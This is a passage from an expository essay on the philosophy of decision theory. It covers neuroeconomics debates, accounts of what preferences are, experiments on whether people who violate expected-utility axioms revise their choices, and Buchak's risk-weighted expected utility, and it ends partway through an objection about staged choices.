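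### Replies to Gul and Pesendorfer

A 2006 post on the economics website Econlib accepts the logic of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument. Results in one field can't contradict a field that studies something else, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But the post objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. Camerer makes the same objection in *The case for mindful economics* and adds that there is no point in debating a definition. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether brain data can help economists predict choices.

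Camerer's best example concerns aversion to bets with unknown odds, like those in Ellsberg's urn. Gul and Pesendorfer had written that their opponents had no example of using brain scans to measure a quantity in a model of choice. Camerer replies that he, Ming Hsu and other colleagues did this in 2005. They estimated each participant's aversion to unknown odds from choices, and found that it varied with activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex. Extending this relationship to people with no activity there, they predicted a value of 0.85 for patients with damage to the area. The estimate from the patients' own choices was 0.82. This is one successful prediction about a small and unusual group, but it concerns choices, which Gul and Pesendorfer accept as the test of a theory.

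Camerer also points out that about a dozen theories explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. If two of them predict behaviour equally well so far, he would take more seriously the one that fits what we know about the brain. Companies and regulators might also want to predict demand for a new kind of product without past purchases to go by. He grants that economists can often restate psychological findings in their own terms. For example, diners who drink alcohol tip about two percentage points more, and an economist can say that alcohol and tipping are complements. But he thinks such translations eventually become more trouble than they are worth.

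Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, takes a position between the two. His framework makes it clear what they disagree about. Let y be a person's choices, x the conditions that economists usually measure, such as prices and income, and ω everything else that affects her, including her brain's characteristics. An economist studies the relationship

y = f(x, ω)

and usually treats ω as noise. A neuroeconomist divides the same relationship into two steps, where z is brain activity:

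z = Z(x, ω) and y = Y(z, x, ω)

Suppose an economist wants to know the effect of a tax, and two theories of the brain disagree about Z and Y. If the theories imply the same relationship between prices and purchases, she doesn't need to decide between them. If they imply different relationships, she can compare both with data on purchases. She seems not to need evidence about the brain in either case.

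Bernheim accepts this in principle, but notes that the ideal data are often missing. In the example of the four actions that produce juice, an observer who only sees the third action chosen repeatedly can't tell whether the chooser compares values or has simply learned what to do. If that action is removed, a chooser who compares values will switch at once to the fourth, while one who has only learned what to do will have no tendency towards any of the remaining actions and must learn again. Removing the action would reveal the difference, but if the observer can't do that, knowing how the chooser's brain works would help her predict what would happen.

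In a shorter chapter, *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making* (2009), Bernheim describes some practical uses for neuroscience. Suppose an economist wants to know whether a tax-free savings account makes people save more. People who open one may be more patient than others and would have saved more anyway, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate the effect. A biological measure of patience, if anyone found one, could help to correct this. Bernheim rejects Camerer's comparison with the theory of the firm, which improved when economists began to study what goes on inside companies. He does so because people inside a company make exchanges with each other, which economists already study, and there are no such exchanges inside a mind. He also expects many psychologists to see the economists' position as radical behaviourism, because psychologists want to know why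 one person acts as she does at a given moment, whereas economists usually care about averages over many people.

Harrison and Ross object that Gul and Pesendorfer apply their rule selectively. An interest rate also summarises a process involving many people's decisions, and economists include it in their models. The rule seems to exclude only processes inside the skull, which Harrison and Ross call "a mere prejudice". They are nonetheless sceptical about much brain-scanning research and describe a case in which ignoring the brain works well. Investors may each learn in their own way how often to trade, from brokers' fees and other people's results, and end up close to the same best answer. An economist who calculates that answer could predict the group's behaviour better than a psychologist who had studied each investor in detail.

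Another reply is that economists have never relied on choices alone. Burkhard Schipper's *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard theory has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal, so economists already use other evidence. For example, no choice could reveal that the dinner guest prefers taking one of several apples to taking the last one, because no basket offers her both options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also went beyond choices when they used response times to distinguish real violations of independence from noise. Economists who considered only choices would have to give up that evidence, even though it helps answer a question they themselves ask about preferences.

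### What a brain finding could show

For an economist who uses expected utility theory only to predict choices, a finding about the brain is useful if it improves the predictions, but it can't refute the theory directly. Even if nobody's brain contained a value signal, the theory could still predict choices correctly. Finding a value signal in every brain wouldn't by itself confirm the theory either, since people who make the Allais choices, which violate the theory, might have value signals too.

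The findings matter more to someone who thinks utilities or preferences are real states that help cause choices. Even then, they need not expect to find a preference in one place or one type of cell. A functionalist, who identifies a preference by what it does, can accept one spread across several brain areas. It would be more damaging to find that the brain has no ranking of two bets that stays the same when a person switches from choosing between them to pricing them. This would support the view that people construct their preferences as they answer.

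Evidence for expected utility as a psychological theory would have to come from gambles. Suppose a set of cells measured utility, with a response of 0 to no juice and 20 to a large drink. If the theory is right, the cells should respond at 10 to a 50% chance of the drink and at 2 to a 10% chance. In someone who gives extra weight to small chances, the response to the 10% chance might be 4. Her brain would still contain a value signal, but she would not be maximising expected utility.

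If expected utility theory is a standard of rationality, studies of the brain can help explain why people fall short of it. Rescaling may be an efficient way to use neurons with a limited range, but may also cause occasional mistakes. That would make the mistakes easier to understand, but the option chosen would still be the worse one. The distinction between wanting and liking matters most to economists who use choices to judge what is good for people. If someone keeps choosing a food she no longer enjoys, giving her more of it would satisfy the preference her choices reveal without making her better off.

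## What philosophers take preferences to be

Whether an experiment can show that someone lacks a stable preference depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts by roughly defining preferring A to B as considering A more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists would reject this definition because it treats a preference as an attitude, while they use the word only to describe what people choose. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, traces the current debate to Gul and Pesendorfer's case for mindless economics, which provoked philosophers to defend several rival accounts of preference.

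### Three accounts of preference

Behaviourists about economics identify preferences with patterns of choice, but Beck points out that they need not be behaviourists about the mind in general. An economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean that she likes red more, as long as she knows that she uses "prefer" differently in her models.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real states of mind. In their example, Franz walks to Starbucks because he prefers to drink coffee and believes that he can get some there but not at his office. They compare such states to electrons, which physicists accept as real although nobody observes them directly. Their version of mentalism is functionalist, meaning that a state counts as a preference because it combines with beliefs to produce choices. It doesn't matter what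 the state consists of, so a company or a rat could have preferences too.

Dietrich and List think behaviourists confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but they want to know how people lived. Likewise, choices may be an economist's main evidence even if her theory is about more than choices. Psychologists and linguists largely gave up behaviourism after Noam Chomsky attacked it in 1959. He argued, for example, that children learning to speak hardly ever make certain kinds of grammatical mistake, which would be surprising if they learned by trial and error alone. Dietrich and List agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't replace decision theory with brain science. But they don't think this counts against mentalism, since describing someone's mind is different from describing her brain.

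Hausman's account is more demanding. He takes a preference to be a "total comparative evaluation", a person's ranking of two options all things considered, and thinks it is closer to a judgement than to a desire. He says that having complete preferences of this kind would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement". Richard Bradley also treats preferences as overall judgements, but adds that someone who prefers an option must be disposed to choose it. The philosopher Erik Angner objects that economists show little sign of using the word "preference" in Hausman's sense, and Moscati agrees.

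These accounts describe some of the experimental findings differently:

| Finding | If a preference is a pattern of choice | If it is an inner state with a causal role | If it is an overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make the Allais choices | Their preferences violate independence | The same, if the choices reflect their inner states | The same, if the choices reflect their judgements |
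| People choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot | They follow one pattern when choosing and another when pricing | Perhaps no single state guides both answers | They judge the bets differently each time, or name a price that doesn't match their judgement |
| People say they can't rank two gambles, then pick one | They have a preference if they reliably pick the same one | They have a preference if some state in them steadily favours one | They have no preference |
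| The brain has no single value signal | This has no bearing on preference | It matters only if nothing else plays the role | It matters little, since people might reach judgements in another way |

Francesco Guala defends a position between behaviourism and mentalism. He takes a preference to be a disposition to choose one option over another, given certain beliefs and circumstances. The disposition depends mainly on psychological mechanisms in a person, but on something else in a committee, a jellyfish or a robot. Knowing that an agent has the disposition is therefore informative even if we don't know what produces it.

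### Sam and the wasabi

The argument from belief is that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. Beck illustrates it with an example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. If her preference is simply her choice, she prefers eating the wasabi to leaving it, and we should expect her to do it again.

A change in belief can also change a choice while preferences stay the same. A diner who wants a vegetarian meal orders falafel. If she came to think the falafel contained meat, she would order something else, but she would want a vegetarian meal just as much. The same applies to the decision about living on a boat. With a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 110, compared with 100 for staying at home. If the chance fell to 30%, the expected utility of living on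 the boat would be 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 20 = 74, and staying at home would be better. Because the choice can change without any change in the utilities, the utilities alone can't be a record of what a person chooses.

The argument is weaker in consumer theory, where revealed preference began, because economists there usually assume that shoppers know what they are buying.

A behaviourist can reply that beliefs are among the circumstances of a choice. On this view, preferring falafel to a kebab means choosing it in circumstances that include believing it to be vegetarian. Guala considers this reply but thinks it defeats the behaviourist's purpose, which was to do without psychological concepts. Thoma is willing to pay that price. In a 2021 paper that Beck discusses, she proposes two rules for describing a person's options:

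- The description must fit what the person believes about the options and their consequences, provided that those beliefs are consistent.
- It must include any feature that affects her choices, meaning that she would sometimes choose differently if she believed the feature were absent.

By the first rule, Sam chose what she believed was avocado. By the second, the description of the dinner guest's options should include "the last apple", because her choice depends on whether she thinks another apple is left. Economists who follow these rules have to refer to beliefs, but Thoma argues that they don't have to refer to motives.

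Beck replies that the second rule reintroduces motives. A feature affects the guest's choice because she cares about it, and other philosophers have already proposed describing options by whatever features affect people's preferences. If both rules select the same features, they differ only in wording.

This reply is less damaging than it looks. An observer can find out which features matter to the guest, without any theory of why they matter, by changing what she believes about the basket and watching what she does. If the two rules are equivalent, a behaviourist can say that the mentalist is the one who has only added a label.

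Thoma's second rule has a different weakness. Taken literally, it makes even the wording of the disease problem part of the options, so people can change their choice with the wording without being inconsistent. Broome would exclude the wording by asking what it is rational to care about, but a behaviourist can't easily do that.

### A choice cannot explain itself

Sen's complaint that revealed preference theory is circular has a causal version. If a diner's preference for vegetarian food is just her choosing it, "she ordered the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" means that she ordered it because she ordered it, and nothing can cause itself. Economists often cite preferences as causes of choices, so behaviourism seems to misdescribe their work. Behaviourists have answered this argument from causal explanation in several ways.

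Kate Vredenburgh defends the idea that we can explain a choice by showing how it fits a pattern. Ian Little made a similar point in 1949 using a map of England, which he thought explains the terrain even though it is constructed only from that terrain. The comparison works better for prediction than for explanation, because a walker can use a map to learn that there is a river beyond the next hill, but not why the river is there.

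Vredenburgh and others have also appealed to the interventionist account of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if Y would change under a "surgical" change to X, one that affects X alone and cuts it off from its usual causes. On this account, one choice can cause another. For example, if I choose to turn on the gas, I then choose to light it. If someone had blocked my way to the stove, I would have done neither. So the preferences that economists treat as causes may be earlier choices.

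Beck tests this idea on the independence axiom. According to the axiom, someone who prefers coffee to tea should also prefer a ticket that wins her coffee if a coin lands heads to one that wins her tea if it does. Suppose her choice of coffee causes her choice of the coffee ticket.

1. Some mechanism in her normally produces both choices.
2. We intervene on the first choice alone, so that her hand takes the tea while the mechanism stays as it was.
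3. The unchanged mechanism still leads her to choose the coffee ticket.
4. So her first choice didn't cause her second. The mechanism caused both.

A behaviourist could avoid this conclusion by denying that any mechanism lies behind people's choices, but that is hard to believe. She could also object that a preference is a whole pattern of choice, which forcing a single choice doesn't change. That is fair, but changing the pattern would mean changing whatever produces it. As Beck notes, it is then hard to say how the behaviourist's view differs from functionalism.

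A more promising answer is that the causes are the contexts in which people choose. A behaviourist can treat a preference as a set of claims of the form "in context K, she chooses x". When the price of apples rises and a shopper buys pears instead, the higher price explains the change.

Guala's example of two neighbours is harder to handle in this way. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give, and regrets that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give anything even if everyone else did. A behaviourist can describe this difference, because Tony would contribute if he expected others to and Vince wouldn't. But the context now includes each man's expectations, which are psychological states.

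Beck adds that Tony's regret is evidence about what he would do if others gave, and that a behaviourist can't easily explain why. The behaviourist might have noticed that people who express regret often contribute later, but without such a record she would have no reason to treat the two men differently. A mentalist, however, can say that Tony regrets losing the fair because he wants it.

### Coffee on one day, tea on the next

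In 1974, David Lewis called decision theory the core of "our common-sense theory of persons". He and Donald Davidson are also associated with the more ambitious claim that someone who knew all the physical facts about a person could work out what she believes, desires and means. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson dispute an argument that uses this claim to support physicalism about the mind.

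In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) objects to Lewis's starting point. She accepts that we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, but denies that the preferences in economists' models are everyday desires. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, though both were available each time. He knows that she prefers the taste of coffee, and that on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm.

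| | No important meeting | Important meeting |
|---|---|---|
| What she drinks | Coffee | Tea |
| Everyday explanation | She prefers the taste of coffee | She wants to keep her nerves down |
| Preference in a simple model | Coffee over tea | Tea over coffee |
| Preference in a finer model | Coffee with no meeting over tea with no meeting | Tea before a meeting over coffee before a meeting |

The simple model contradicts itself. The flatmate can't fix it by saying that she is indifferent between the drinks, because on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it and she had to look for it. He has to describe the outcomes in more detail, including the meeting. To cover other mornings, he may also have to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, whether she is in a hurry, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present.

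These descriptions soon become unwieldy. If five yes-or-no circumstances matter, there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of morning and 64 outcomes, because she could have either drink on each. A complete ranking would cover 2,016 pairs of outcomes. Most of these pairs involve two different kinds of morning, so she could never choose between the two outcomes by choosing a drink.

Thoma argues that preferences this detailed explain little. If we ask a child why she swapped one picture card for another and she says she preferred it, we learn almost nothing. We want to know whether the new card completes a set or is just prettier. Similarly, the desire to stay calm explains why someone chooses a cup of tea, and would help to explain many other choices. An economist can infer this desire from a pattern of choices without supposing that a detailed preference lies between the desire and the choice. A mentalist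 might say that inferring desires from real preferences is safer than inferring them from choices. Thoma answers that preferences and choices differ only when someone acts against her preference, and in that case the preference doesn't explain what she did.

She also doubts that people usually have such detailed preferences. On an ordinary morning she is half asleep and thinks only of coffee. She doesn't compare "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I'm not late" with the alternatives. If she had a meeting, the thought of it would probably stop her, so her choices can be consistent without an overall evaluation. Some psychological theories describe choice similarly. In decision field theory, for example, people attend to one feature of an option at a time and choose when the running total passes a threshold, without having to evaluate the option as a whole.

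Forming one wouldn't necessarily be more rational, either. Someone who drinks coffee may be doing what best satisfies her desires overall, even if she never weighed them up. Thoma cites experiments from the early 1990s as evidence that people are often happier with their decisions when they haven't gone through their reasons first. She concludes that treating preferences as states of mind would limit decision theory to unusually careful choices, whereas a behavioural reading also covers habits, impulses and the behaviour of rats and pigeons.

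Her argument is strong against Hausman's account. It also suggests a simple explanation for constructed preferences. If people rarely have attitudes to fully described outcomes, they will often have to form them on the spot when an experimenter asks about such outcomes.

The argument is weaker against functionalism. Beck objects that Thoma uses everyday psychology to define what a preference must do, and then finds nothing in the models that does it. Functionalists commonly use scientific theories to define that role instead. If economic theory defines it, the whole mechanism that leads someone to choose coffee on most days and tea before meetings can count as her preference. She needn't be aware of all of it, and not all of it need be active every morning. This account also keeps the advantages that Thoma claims for behaviourism, since it assumes no particular psychological processes, applies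 to many kinds of agent and keeps economics separate from psychology.

Thoma anticipated this move and replied that calling the mechanism a preference adds nothing to the explanation, so we should do without it. Beck answers that if this were a good reason, it would also count against preferences that people form by careful deliberation. "She chose coffee because she judged it better overall" explains little about a single choice. Preferences explain more when we consider many choices together, because the mechanism has to be one that could produce all of them. Philosophers call this a program explanation, which narrows down the possible causes without identifying a particular one.

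Beck illustrates this with an observer who sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits everything the observer has seen. It summarises those choices adequately but is false as a claim about the mechanism, because a meeting would change her choice. However, this example works only against a behaviourist who considers only actual choices. Thoma's definition includes what a person would choose, and the coffee drinker would choose tea before a meeting. A behaviourist who uses that definition can therefore also call the function false.

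The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Both accept that the coffee drinker would choose tea before a meeting and that something in her makes this true. They disagree about whether to call that thing her preference. Christopher Clarke, who defends behaviourism, treats "preference" as a technical term that economists may define to suit their work. For much of economics, the choice of definition may not matter.

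It matters more what preferences are when people don't choose consistently. Moscati agrees with Thoma that ignoring the psychology behind choices has benefits, but complains that she doesn't consider the drawbacks. Thoma allows that economists may want to study that psychology when people systematically violate expected utility theory. The Allais choices, framing effects and preference reversals are such violations.

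### Okasha's split verdict

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that we should treat people's utilities and degrees of belief as psychologically real when we describe how they choose. He also argues that we need the behaviouristic reading, on which these numbers only represent a person's preferences, to say how people ought to choose. He applies "behaviouristic" here to utilities and degrees of belief, so his contrast resembles the one between realists and constructivists about utility.

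The descriptive half fits the case for mentalism, since a number that merely summarises someone's preferences can't cause them. Dietrich and List agree with this half but find the normative half more provocative. To see why someone might accept the normative half, suppose Maya's desires for a bad, a middling and an excellent holiday have real strengths of 0, 60 and 100. She is indifferent between the middling holiday and a gamble with an 80% chance of the excellent one and a 20% chance of the bad one. Her preferences obey all the axioms.

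| Holiday | Strength of desire | Utility constructed from her preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 60 | 80 |
| Excellent | 100 | 100 |

Maya can keep the middling holiday or swap it for a 70% chance of the excellent one, and she keeps it. If we measure value by strength of desire, the gamble is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the middling holiday is worth 60, so she seems to have made a mistake. If we measure it by constructed utility, the gamble is still worth 70 but the middling holiday is worth 80, so she chose correctly. She may dislike risk, which is consistent with the axioms.

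Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns only the constructed utilities, so anyone who defends maximising expected utility by defending the axioms must mean those utilities. A realist would need another argument, such as that people who average their strengths of desire do better over many decisions, but that argument has little force for someone choosing one holiday.

*Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, sets out a problem with using the behavioural reading to guide choices. If utility only measures preference, and people always prefer what they choose, the theory can tell someone to keep her preferences consistent but can't restrict what she does in a new situation, because whatever she chooses there will reveal a new preference.

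This overstates the problem a little. The traveller's earlier answers about holidays implied that she should take Dublin over a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. But she could instead take the coin toss and revise one of those answers, and the axioms don't determine which one she should change.

Treating preferences themselves as choices creates a more serious difficulty. Someone deciding between holidays can't consult a choice she hasn't made yet, but she can ask herself which holiday she would rather have, and she may notice that two of her judgements conflict. Sen argued that choices by themselves can't contradict each other, so a behaviourist will find it hard to explain what is wrong with someone whose choices go in a circle. If preferences are judgements, they could at least be mistaken.

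We can combine the two views by treating Maya's preferences as real judgements and her utilities as only a convenient summary of them. Okasha's normative conclusion is plausible when we apply it to utilities, as he does, but it would be a mistake to extend it to preferences.

Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, doubts that expected utility theory, on either reading, establishes what anyone should do. As a theory of rationality, it only defines what it means to be rational. People who want to be rational in that sense can use it as a guide, just as people who want to be altruistic can use a theory of altruism. If she is right, deciding what utilities are won't settle whether anyone ought to follow the axioms.

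### What each account risks

The less a theorist assumes about preferences, the harder it is for an experiment to prove her wrong. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics. Praxeological Foundations (2026)* assumes almost as little as possible. It builds on Murray Rothbard's idea of demonstrated preference, on which a choice shows what someone prefers only at the moment of choosing. Each preference has a time attached, so a woman who picks tea over coffee at nine o'clock and coffee over tea at ten has had two preferences that do not conflict.

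Experiments on transitivity can't count against this view, because they compare choices that people make at different times. For the same reason, Afriat's test for a single utility function can't be applied. But the view also means that we can't use a person's choices at nine and ten to predict what she will choose at eleven. Ordinary revealed preference theory assumes that a ranking lasts from one choice to the next. People can therefore violate it, but when they don't, economists can use it to make predictions.

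*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality (2026)*, by contrast, makes a definite claim about the mind, that preferences result from a process in which the brain completes patterns, drawing on memories, the social situation and the person's sense of who she is. On this view, if someone who loved rock music now loves electronic music, her preferences have changed because her memories and context have changed. The paper contrasts this with revealed preference models, which fail when a person's preferences change.

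Economists could allow for the change by attaching dates to her tastes, but if they do this freely they end up close to Rothbard's position. The new theory fits the evidence for constructed preferences well. The paper's case for it rests partly on simplicity, since a single mechanism is supposed to reproduce everything that theories based on reward or preference explain, with rationality as one of the norms that people learn. This is not yet evidence that the mechanism exists. The theory would have to predict something its rivals don't, such as which people will reverse their preferences and when. The theory is also compatible with a modest functionalism, because a preference someone forms on the spot may still cause the choice she makes a moment later.

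How much risk functionalists take depends on how they define a preference's role. Moscati complains that Dietrich and List make preferences real by fiat when they tell us to believe in whatever our best theories of choice contain. Economists and psychologists don't agree on a best theory, and some of them explain choices by rules of thumb, using models that contain no preferences. Functionalism gives no basis for deciding which kind of model to believe.

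If any mechanism that produces a person's choices can count as her preference, as in Beck's treatment of coffee and tea, almost everyone who chooses has preferences. A preference reversal then shows only that the mechanism is complicated. A stricter functionalist could require that a single state guide what someone chooses, what price she asks and what she says she wants. The preference reversal experiments would then be strong evidence that many people have no such state for many pairs of bets. But where people do have one, it would help explain, for example, why someone who asks a high price for a painting also refuses to swap it and misses it when it is gone.

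## Whether findings about people can count against a standard of rationality

Defenders of expected utility theory argue that if the theory is a standard of rationality, the Allais choices and preference reversals show only that people fall short of it. They compare violations of the axioms to mistakes in long division, which people often make without anyone concluding that the rules of division are wrong.

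Samuelson and Savage were recommending expected utility theory as a standard of rationality before most of the behavioural evidence against it had been gathered. They were already doing so in May 1952, at a conference in Paris where Allais attacked the theory. Allais agreed that the issue was whether a rational person should obey its axioms, but he thought one way to find out was to see what prudent people who understood probability chose.

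Violating the axioms is less like making a mistake in arithmetic than it seems. We can check a division by multiplying back, and the person who made the mistake will accept the result, but we have no such check on a preference for a certain million over a gamble. Defenders of the axioms usually say instead that the axioms seem right on reflection, or that people who violate them do badly by their own standards. Findings about people could therefore count against the standard if people reject the axioms after thinking about them, have good reasons to violate them, or can't follow them.

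### Savage changes his mind

Over lunch in Paris, Allais asked Savage to choose between two pairs of gambles like A and B, and C and D. Savage chose A and D, which violated his own theory. In his 1954 book he explained why he later changed D to C. His reasoning, in terms of the hundred numbered tickets, went as follows:

1. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. Those tickets give him no reason to choose either way.
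2. If it is between 1 and 11, A and C both pay the smaller prize for certain, while B and D both give ten chances in eleven of a prize five times as large.
3. So both choices depend on whether he would give up the certain prize for that gamble.
4. He wouldn't, so he should choose A and C.

Savage still felt drawn to his original choices, but thought he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for over $2,000 who is tempted to add a $93.85 radio because the extra cost looks trifling. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

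Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, ask how someone can reason their way to satisfying an axiom. Broome had pointed out that believing rationality requires something of you doesn't tell you how to achieve it. Someone who learns that her circular preferences are irrational still doesn't know which one to give up. Savage avoided this problem by finding a question whose answer settled both choices, instead of reasoning from the axiom. If he had preferred the gamble in step 3, he would have kept D and changed A to B.

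Dietrich and colleagues conclude that people can correct their own violations of the axioms, but that this doesn't help economists who want to do it for them. Supporters of "nudges", policies that steer people towards better choices without forbidding any, often say that nudges only help people avoid what those people would themselves call errors. To do that, supporters need to know which preference is the error, and they can't learn this from the violation of an axiom.

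Allais would have objected to step 1. He thought that the chances in a gamble could complement one another, so that the value of eleven chances of winning a fortune depends on whether the other 89 tickets also bring a fortune or bring nothing. Savage's reasoning makes independence vivid, but someone who shares Allais's view has no reason to ignore tickets 12 to 100.

### Asking people to reconsider

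The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a way of behaving is rational for a person if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Gilboa would count expected utility theory as a successful standard if people who violate it want to change their choices once they understand the theory.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had already run a test of this kind in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais problems. Those who violated independence read an argument for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read an argument for Allais's position. Everyone then chose again, and violating independence was still the most common pattern. But the sample was small and the prizes were imaginary.

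Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people violated independence, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading the argument for doing so. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 31 switched to the Allais choices after reading the argument for those. A larger share of people thus switched after reading the argument for Savage's position (53%) than after reading the one for Allais's (36%). The total number of violators barely changed, from 60 to 61, but the direction of the violations did. They had been about equally common in both directions before the arguments, and afterwards 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 the opposite ones. Each person read only the argument against their own first choices, so we don't know what people would choose after reading both.

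Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before showing them any gambles. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw six rules, including transitivity and independence, with coloured circles standing for unspecified gambles. For each rule, participants could either let it determine their choice or choose for themselves. They also saw the reverse of each rule, such as one that selects C over A for someone who prefers A to B and B to C. About 85% accepted the original rules, and about 10% accepted the reversed ones.

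The participants then chose between gambles that had produced violations in earlier experiments. People who had accepted a rule violated it about as often as people who hadn't. Whenever someone's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the conflict. The participant could then change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. A shorter online experiment with 500 people focused on independence.

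| Rule and experiment | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, because people who resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom they had picked usually changed their choices to fit the axiom. The evidence is weaker for independence than for the axioms as a group. In the laboratory, people left nearly half of their conflicts with independence unresolved. Online, they changed their choices to fit a reversed version of independence just as often as to fit independence itself. Hardly anyone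 could have a good reason to follow the reversed version, so some people may go along with whatever rule they picked earlier.

The online participants also took a test of how well they check their first intuitions. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that more careful thinkers are more attached to independence.

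Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. People changed their choices to fit the real rule more often than the reversed one for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the condition that someone who picks an option from a menu of three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the menu condition, though the effect was smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not see why their choices violate the more complicated axioms, even after an explanation. If so, someone who leaves a conflict with independence unresolved hasn't necessarily rejected the axiom.

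Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the original design favoured the axioms. They left out the reversed rules because almost any rule seems sensible by comparison. They presented the gambles so that people could see what they would have won by choosing differently, which gives someone who wants to avoid regret a reason to violate an axiom. They also let all 237 participants reconsider their choices, including those who had rejected the rules.

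Only 40% of the participants accepted branch independence, the condition that the Allais choices violate. It requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when we change a payoff they share. In the earlier experiment, 82% had accepted it. Of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify, about 70% were intentional, meaning the person kept the choices and ended up rejecting the axiom. The other 30% were mistakes, where the person accepted the axiom and changed the choices to fit. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes even for transitivity. But the researchers had picked gambles where regret might matter, so we can't use these shares to estimate how often people violate the axioms intentionally in general.

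Gilboa's test therefore gives mixed results for the axioms. Many people stand by choices that violate independence, while others correct them as Savage did. The proportions depend on how the experimenter explains the axiom and which gambles she uses. Someone who thinks everyone should obey independence can still say that those who reject it haven't understood it. That is hard to rule out, but it becomes less plausible as experimenters explain the axiom better. General agreement wouldn't prove the axiom correct either, since everyone could accept a bad rule.

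### Caring about the gamble as a whole

In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the Allais choices can be reasonable. She adds a third element to utility and probability: how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Two people might agree about the odds and value money equally, but one might care more about what she is guaranteed to get.

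To calculate a gamble's risk-weighted expected utility, list its outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

u(x₁) + r(chance of at least x₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(chance of at least x₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of the improvement's value, so the agent is cautious.

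Suppose that in the Allais gambles, winning nothing, $1 million or $5 million has a utility of 0, 1 or 2 respectively.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million | 1.09 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |

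A has a higher risk-weighted value than B, and D has a higher one than C, which matches the preferences Allais predicted. In both pairs, the riskier option lowers the chance of winning at least $1 million by one percentage point. The fall from 100% to 99% reduces the risk-weighted value by 0.0199, while the fall from 11% to 10% reduces it by only 0.0021. The chance of the larger prize adds 0.01 in both cases, which outweighs the second reduction but not the first.

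We could also fit the Allais choices into expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more finely, as with the last apple. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million could count as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. Buchak thinks this misdescribes many cautious people, who may feel no special regret about any single outcome but care about the gamble's worst possible outcome and the spread of its outcomes. Her theory also rules out more than unlimited redescription would, including circular preferences and preferences for an option that is worse whichever ticket is drawn.

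The main objection is that people who follow Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) can do worse than they need to when they choose in stages. *REU maximizers choose dominated options* makes this objection with an agent called Rhoda, who has the Allais preferences. Suppose Rhoda has the utilities and risk function above, and will learn whether the ticket is between 1 and 11 before choosing between A and B.

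1. If the ticket is between 12 and 100, she gets $1 million whatever she chooses.
2. If it is between 1 and 11, she can have $1 million for certain, which is worth 1, or a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. She will take the gamble.
3. She can foresee this, so to her, waiting is the same as choosing B, which is worth 0.9901.
4. Someone offers to guarantee her the $1 million now for a small fee, which lowers its utility to 0.995. She accepts.

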